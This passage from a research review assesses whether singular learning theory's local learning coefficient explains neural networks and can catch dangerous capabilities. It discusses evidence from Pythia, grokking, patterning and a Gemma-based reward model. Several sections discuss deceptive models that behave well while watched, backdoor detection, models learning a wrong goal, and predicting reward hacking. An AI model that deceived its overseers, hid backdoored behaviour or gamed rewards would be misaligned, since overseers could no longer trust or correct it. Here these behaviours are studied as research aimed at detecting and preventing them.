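Large models are also easier to measure than to explain. According to Ji and colleagues, SLT estimates at this scale had covered only whole models or components whose roles nobody had established independently. Gordon and colleagues found that the clusters from Pythia-14M held together in models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but a new search in the larger models found only 241 to 358 clusters. They suggest that sampling gets harder and distances get noisier as models grow. They have not shown that the method works on the most advanced models.

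### Does the LLC add anything to curvature?

Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards around a solution, and researchers used it to study neural networks long before the LLC. Relying on curvature means approximating the loss near a solution as a quadratic bowl. SLT's argument for the LLC is that this approximation often fails. For example, w⁴ has no curvature at its minimum, but its LLC is 1/4. If LLC estimates in practice only reproduced the curvature, they could still be useful, but their success would not support SLT, and a simpler measurement might work just as well.

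Wang and colleagues compared the LLC with total curvature in their small model. Total curvature showed some of the boundaries between stages and partly separated the types of attention head, but it was noisier and missed the boundary between the second and third stages. They found the LLC clearer, though curvature was easier to measure without careful tuning.

Ji and colleagues, at the University of California, Los Angeles, ran an outside test on Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters. They studied how it closes nested brackets at all 154 public checkpoints. They first used interventions alone to identify a circuit of 26 components, so that their account of the mechanism would not depend on geometry. They then compared the geometry around each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 blocks of neurons) with how much the predictions changed when they removed that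 component's output.

The table shows median partial rank correlations between changes in geometry and changes in effect from one checkpoint to the next. A value of 1 would mean that both sets of changes ranked in the same order from smallest to largest. The correlations are partial because the researchers first removed the influence of the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step.

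| Measure of a component | Its own effect | Median effect across the model | Effect of a random other component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.08 |
| Sensitivity to scaling its output | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

Most of the agreement between geometry and mechanism (0.51) reflects a trend that the components share, because a component's curvature followed the median effect across the model almost as well as its own effect. Sensitivity to scaling was far more specific to each component, but scaling an output is close to a small version of removing it, so a high correlation is expected.

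The number of constrained directions is the closest of the three to what the LLC should measure. It was specific to each component, but across the 26 components of the bracket circuit, its correlation with each component's own effect was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that these components grew more important along directions that the data already constrained. That growth raises the curvature but not the count, so an LLC might not show that a circuit is getting stronger.

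They also found that the estimate contains almost nothing beyond curvature as long as the parameters stay where the model's predictions are preserved. At one setting that begins to count directions, the extra part was typically 0.03% of the estimate.

Standard sampling picks up more than curvature, but only because it leaves this region. After s steps of size η, the noise alone moves each weight by about √(ηs), which is 0.04 for 160 steps of size 0.00001. At that step size, the weights typically ended up about three times their usual size away from their starting values. At a step size of 0.0001, they ended up about seven times their usual size away. None of the walks stayed in the region, and at the smaller step size at least 21 of the 24 estimates were negative. A pull about 7,000 times stronger would have kept the walks inside, but they would then have reflected the pull rather than the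 loss.

These results make it doubtful that standard estimates in large models measure the LLC as SLT defines it, but they do not show that the estimates are useless. Across training, the estimates from wide-ranging walks tracked how well a simple probe could read the distance to the last open bracket from the model's internal activity, with a correlation of 0.46. No local measure tracked this. But for changes between adjacent checkpoints the correlation was only 0.02, so the estimates did not show when that information formed.

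The test covered one model and one artificial task. When Ji and colleagues used brackets in natural text, the correlation between local LLC estimates and effects in the final model fell from 0.64 to 0.16. Their sampler also added noise of the same size to every weight. Gordon and colleagues used a sampler that adapts to each weight, so the displacements may differ in Timaeus's own work.

### Was "intractable" the right word?

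Other research on finished models also counts against the word. Anthropic's 2025 circuit tracing method trains a more readable substitute for part of a model, then maps how the substitute's units affect one another on a given prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applies the method to the smallest GPT-2 model.

The bracket circuit in Pythia-1B is another example. Ji and colleagues identified it with standard interventions. Their description of what its components write preserved about 76% of the model's preference for the correct closing bracket over a wrong one.

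Hoogland was talking about an exhaustive picture, though, which is a much larger task than explaining one behaviour. Neither approach has produced an exhaustive picture of even a small language model. "Intractable" was therefore too strong for finding particular structures in a finished network, and remains unproven for understanding the whole network. None of these studies ran a fair test of the developmental approach, which would give two teams the same model and resources but only one of them the checkpoints.

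Tigges et al. (2024) found in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* that different attention heads may take over parts of a circuit during training while the overall algorithm stays the same. This is a reason to expect less from studying checkpoints across training, because an analysis of one late checkpoint can remain valid later, and following individual heads may reveal many changes that don't affect the algorithm.

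Training history may still be necessary to understand why a network works the way it does. Saphra, who had proposed studying checkpoints without SLT, argued in Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025) that without a model's origins "you don't understand why anything works". Studying a finished network may show how it closes a bracket but not why it learned that method instead of another. This is a better argument for developmental interpretability than the claim that finished models are intractable to interpret, and progress on finished models does not weaken it.

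### Transitions that are too large or too isolated

Hoogland and colleagues worried in 2023 that a transition might involve most of the network. In the small language model, the refined LLC often helped trace a change to particular heads. For example, it showed that the two induction heads formed several thousand steps apart. But the loss of information about simple multigrams affected every head to some extent.

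In Pythia-1B, the components' curvatures rose and fell largely together. Ji and colleagues found that only 21% of the change in a component's curvature came from its own weights, and the rest came from other parts of the network. A change in a component's geometry is therefore weak evidence that the component itself has changed, and the worry about size remains open for larger models.

Researchers have made less progress on the risk that they will understand many separate structures but have no way to combine them. The multigram circuit connects heads in different layers. Gordon and colleagues also found clusters that follow one another in web code, from the opening of a tag through its name and attributes to its closing. But the links between these clusters come from the order of tokens in the text and do not establish that the corresponding parts of the model interact.

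Ji and colleagues tested directly whether separate measurements add up. The eight attention heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B can partly stand in for one another, so removing all of them does far more damage than the total from removing each alone. Changes in the heads' combined curvature had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of the separate effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together. A measure designed to detect interactions between pairs of components did better than chance, but its correlations within the circuit were only about 0.15.

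## Can it catch dangerous capabilities as they form?

Hoogland's third claim combines detecting a dangerous capability when a model first acquires it, before it becomes hard to remove, with steering the model during a transition, when a small intervention might be enough to prevent the capability. Either could work without the other, since researchers might notice a capability in time and still fail to remove it, or might steer a model well without ever locating a transition.

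### Noticing a change in time

Wentworth's argument that extrapolation fails at transitions made detecting them seem especially urgent. The argument is weaker if changes are slow, since stages as long as those in Timaeus's regression model give an observer plenty of time to watch. It still applies to quick shifts like those of the mouse looking for cheese, where it is hard to get any warning.

In the exchange under the agenda by Hoogland and colleagues, Samin asked about warnings using the example of grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later, often abruptly, learns to handle new ones. Samin suspected that training slowly builds the general solution long before it affects the network's answers. Murfet thought this reasonable. He also guessed that researchers could understand a new structure from the transition itself, without going back to earlier steps.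 If he is right, researchers who detect a transition as it happens could understand the new structure, but perhaps too late to prevent it.

The evidence on grokking fits Samin's suspicion. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes networks learning modular addition, in which the circuit for the general solution grows gradually while accuracy on new examples is still near chance. Researchers tracked this growth with a progress measure, a number calculated from a network's internals that changes smoothly as a mechanism forms. In some language models, attention patterns that follow syntax also appeared before the models improved on a grammar test.

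Internal changes can therefore come early enough to serve as a warning. But researchers usually derived the progress measure by reverse-engineering the finished mechanism, then applied it to saved checkpoints. They can't derive a measure this way for a capability no model has acquired yet.

The LLC avoids this problem because researchers can estimate it without knowing the mechanism. However, Barez and colleagues call the evidence for it "largely retrospective", since researchers have matched changes in the LLC to known events only after training. They add that nobody has yet shown that a transition can be predicted before it occurs.

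Hoogland's claim did not strictly require prediction, since it would be enough to alert researchers soon after a capability appeared during training. The work on developmental stages doesn't provide that either. It places the boundaries between stages where the smoothed LLC curve levelled off, which an observer can recognise only after some further training. The researchers also couldn't tell from a change in the LLC what the model had learned, and needed separate measurements of structure and behaviour to find out. At best, such an alarm would show them when to use other tools, which was the modest version of the goal in 2023.

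Some methods that don't use SLT have come closer to real forecasts. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower task, makes a capability appear in weaker models than it otherwise would. One group measured how this effect depends on the amount of fine-tuning data, and used small models to predict whether a capability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute. Another group predicted reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing what its users want. Given one case that led to reward hacking and one that didn't, their predictor would rank the two correctly 82% of the time. Barez and colleagues still consider forecasting of safety-relevant transitions underdeveloped.

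### Deception and misaligned values

SLT researchers have published little on the deception and misaligned values that Hoogland hoped to catch. The closest work is the mouse experiment. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) suggests that a similar process may explain why models learn the wrong goal. "Go to the corner" is simpler than "go to the cheese", so a Bayesian learner can prefer it even though it earns less reward. The LLC rose at each shift in the mouse's behaviour, but anyone watching could also see where the mouse was going. A deceptive model would behave well while it was being watched.

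In 2024, Timaeus planned to study hidden behaviour directly. Its funding proposal, *Addressing Immediate AI Safety Concerns through DevInterp*, included a project to build a detector for backdoors, which are behaviours that appear only when the input contains a certain trigger. The idea was that a model with a backdoor might compute differently on slightly different inputs, and that measuring the LLC on each kind of input could reveal this. In August 2026, Hoogland reported that Timaeus had not built the detector. Someone else had independently completed a similar project, using a related tool that estimates how individual training examples influence a model.

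The work on persona vectors, which Barez and colleagues also describe, is closer to what Hoogland wanted. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a trait such as flattery or malice. Changes in a model's character during fine-tuning correlate strongly with movement along the vector. Pushing the model along the vector during fine-tuning limits how much of the trait it acquires. This method doesn't use SLT. It detects and influences a trait as it forms, but someone has to describe the trait in advance.

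### From the right moment to the right data

Hoogland took the idea of influence from magnets. A hot magnet has no overall direction. As it cools past a critical temperature, the Curie temperature, it acquires a north and a south pole, and a tiny outside force can determine which way they point.

The analogy works best when the possible outcomes are equally good, as the two directions of a magnet are. Some arrangements in the toy model of superposition are similarly interchangeable, but an honest model and a deceptive one need not be. If one of them has a lower loss or a lower LLC, a tiny push may not be enough to change the outcome. A direct test would make the same brief change to the training data during a transition and between transitions, then compare the finished models. Timaeus's main experiments on influence instead changed the data from the start of training, so they tested which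 data to use, not when to use them.

In their February 2025 position paper, *You Are What You Eat*, Simon Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues explained this interest in data. They argued that most alignment methods work by changing the training data, for instance by fine-tuning a model on examples of good behaviour or training it on human preferences between answers. The data shape the model's internal structure, which determines how the model behaves in new situations. Two models can perform equally well in training and still behave differently afterwards, so tests of behaviour are not enough.

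According to the free energy formula, a Bayesian learner can prefer a simpler, misaligned solution until it has enough data, even if the aligned solution fits the data best. A perfect specification could therefore still produce a misaligned model. Whether this applies to real training depends on how SGD relates to Bayesian learning, which is unsettled.

In their position paper, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that trial and error will be enough. They reply that steam engines became safe at extreme pressures only with the help of thermodynamics. Hoogland told the story in more detail in a September 2025 talk. After a boiler explosion killed ten people in Norwich in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. The deeper theory came decades later, so the history supports practical measures as much as theory. The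 second objection is that the necessary understanding is out of reach. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues reply that science has overcome such barriers before, but they concede that the objection may turn out to be right.

In 2023 Hoogland emphasised finding the right moment, but by the time of the talk he was describing alignment as "about choosing the right data".

### Patterning

Wang and Murfet turned this idea into a method called patterning, which uses susceptibilities in reverse. Let μ be a list of measurements of the model's structure and h the weights given to different kinds of training data. A small change in the data then changes the structure by

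dμ = χ dh

where χ is the table of susceptibilities. To find the data that would produce a desired change, they calculate

dh = χ⁺ dμ

where χ⁺, the pseudoinverse of χ, picks the smallest suitable change in the data. Suppose a measurement rises by 3 for each unit of extra weight on data of type A and by 4 for type B. To raise it by 1, one could add 0.33 to A alone or 0.25 to B alone. The smallest combined change, by the usual measure of distance, adds 0.12 to A and 0.16 to B, since 3 × 0.12 + 4 × 0.16 = 1.

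They first tried to control the induction circuit in the 3-million-parameter language model. They gave the tokens most closely tied to the circuit 0, 1, 2 or 4 times their normal weight and trained four models at each setting. At zero weight, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. At double and quadruple weight, the heads formed earlier and became stronger. Models trained at quadruple weight often had three induction heads, while models at normal weight usually had one.

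This confirms that susceptibilities can identify relevant data, but the result isn't surprising, because a model that isn't rewarded for continuing repeated patterns is unlikely to develop a circuit for doing so. Calculating the susceptibilities also took about 500 times as much compute as training the model, although Wang and Murfet expect this ratio to fall for larger models.

In the second experiment, a harder test, small transformers had to decide whether strings of brackets were correctly nested. Every training string with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets was also correctly nested, so a model could get every training answer right by either checking the nesting or counting the brackets. The two rules give different answers on strings such as "))((", where a model that checks nesting scores close to 1 and one that only counts scores close to 0.

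Wang and Murfet measured how 1,024 training strings affected the LLC of models that had learned each rule. Strings that were correctly nested except for two extra closing brackets raised the LLC of the nesting solution, so adding more of them should favour counting. When more were added, the mean score on the revealing strings across 100 new models fell from 0.310 to 0.004, and every model learned to count.

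They also added strings with nearly equal numbers of brackets, which they expected to raise the LLC of the counting solution. The mean score rose to 0.497, so more models learned to check nesting. But the LLCs of both solutions fell, and that of the nesting solution fell further. The intervention worked for a reason Wang and Murfet had not predicted. They suggest that the change in the data may have been too large for a method that assumes tiny changes.

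This experiment is relevant to deception because it separated two solutions that behaved identically on all the training data. However, Wang and Murfet already had models that used each rule and a test that distinguished them, and researchers might have neither for deception. Wang and Murfet call the uses of patterning for alignment "prospective". They also plan to adjust the data while a model trains, perhaps only during short critical periods, which would return to Hoogland's idea of a right moment.

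### A larger model

*Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, September 2026) applied patterning to a practical problem in a reward model with 9 billion parameters, built on Google's Gemma 2. Developers use reward models to score a chatbot's answers during training, and these models tend to give higher scores to long or heavily formatted answers, whatever their content.

The researchers measured this bias with RM-Bench, a set of paired answers. In the easy pairs, the better answer is longer or more richly formatted. In the normal pairs, both answers have the same style, and in the hard pairs, the worse answer is the longer or more richly formatted one. The researchers calculated how each training example affected the losses on these groups, reweighted the examples to make the model better on hard pairs and worse on easy ones, and retrained it. They also tried setting separate targets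 for subjects such as chat and code. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs.

| Test | Original | Simple target | Finer target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs | 87.6 | 73.6 | 82.0 |
| Normal pairs | 70.6 | 69.1 | 71.2 |
| Hard pairs | 42.4 | 56.6 | 52.6 |
| RM-Bench overall | 66.9 | 66.4 | 68.6 |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4 | 76.0 | 73.1 |

With the simple target, the model gained 14.2 points on hard pairs and lost 14.0 on easy ones, so it clearly relied less on style. But it did slightly worse on normal pairs, where style doesn't help identify the better answer, so it had not become better at judging content. The finer target raised the overall RM-Bench score but lowered the score on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, by 4.3 points. SteerRM, a rival method that needs no retraining, had gained up to 13.2 points on hard pairs with a different model.

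One advantage of patterning is that researchers can inspect the weight on each training example. With the simple target, accuracy collapsed on questions that sound sensitive but that a model should answer. Wang and colleagues traced much of this drop to a small class of training examples and confirmed the link with an ablation. The weights also worked on Gemma models with 2 billion and 27 billion parameters without being recalculated, and partly worked on a Llama model.

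This is good evidence that susceptibilities can guide the choice of data for a model of practical size, but weaker evidence for Hoogland's safety claim. The researchers worked from a finished model and did not look for transitions. They also defined their goal using benchmark losses, whereas Wang and Murfet had said that patterning differs from other ways of selecting data because it focuses on internal structure. Benchmarks can reveal a preference for long answers, but a deceptive model might pass them.

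### What Timaeus promised for 2025

In its review of 2024, Timaeus announced two projects with the UK AI Security Institute and expected to finish both by April 2025. The first, "singular psychometrics", would test whether SLT could distinguish models that had memorised an evaluation's answers from models that could really solve it. The second would study how far developers or thieves could compress a model, since a smaller file is easier to steal. Timaeus also hoped to demonstrate safety improvements in leading models within 6 to 12 months.

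The table compares these two projects and the others in the 2024 proposal with what Hoogland reported in August 2026.

| Project | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Memorisation in evaluations | Not published |
| Limits of compression | Paper in October 2025 |
| An evaluation based on understanding the model | Fed into the two projects above |
| Backdoor detection | No detector built |
| Simplicity bias and deceptive alignment | Became the position paper and patterning |
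| Jailbreaks that use many examples | Not done, though a later project studied related questions |

Hoogland said the memorisation project had become less valuable because other researchers had independently taken up key ideas from it. Money was also a factor, as Timaeus had asked for $670,000 through the 2024 proposal and received $80,680, about 12%, although other grants kept the organisation running.

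*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) presents a solid result about compression, which is a different question. It proves that the LLC governs how briefly one can describe data with the help of a singular model. The team then rounded the weights of Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters to a limited number of values, and found the smallest number that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. Checkpoints with a higher estimated LLC needed more values. Over much of training the relation was close to linear (R² of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect fit), though the fits left out some checkpoints.

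This gives some independent support to LLC estimates in large models, which Ji and colleagues later questioned. The estimates evidently track something real about how precisely a model's weights must be set. But Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge a likely gap between estimated and true LLCs, and their result doesn't identify any dangerous capability. The improvement in leading models that Timaeus had hoped for did not appear in 2025. The closest result is the reward model of September 2026, an open model much smaller than the leading ones.

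### How funders and founders judged the work

Funders supported further work, and Timaeus grew from four people with about $145,000 in October 2023 to eight people with around $2.5 million for 2025. Adam Gleave of the safety organisation FAR.AI, who advised Timaeus informally, praised the team's execution in a comment on its proposal. But Gleave had not evaluated the research in depth and was sceptical of this kind of theory, because earlier elegant approximations had explained little about neural networks. Gleave expected Timaeus to recognise if the approach was a dead end and change direction.

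In June 2026 the founders joined researchers from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team in a new organisation called Sequent, since renamed Resolution. They wrote in their launch announcement that none of the existing nonprofits working on alignment theory had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. That included Timaeus, although they also cited its work on models with billions of parameters as a rare link between pure theory and practice.

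They also gave SLT a more limited role than Hoogland had in 2023. It might show when to intervene to influence a model most (the "knobs"), but not how the model should behave (the settings). For the settings they looked to scalable oversight, which aims to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. They kept the idea that some moments in training matter more than others, but as a hope for future research. Hoogland sounded similarly cautious in a 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu. He called the understanding of how models acquire capabilities and values from data "still really elementary" and too undeveloped to guarantee that models' goals would match those of humans.

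Resolution then received a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, with $52 million of it dependent on hiring and computing needs. The money supports a portfolio that may also include game theory and several other approaches, and the founders say that all of these approaches could fail. The grant shows the funder's confidence in the team and its broader plan, but it doesn't establish whether SLT works.
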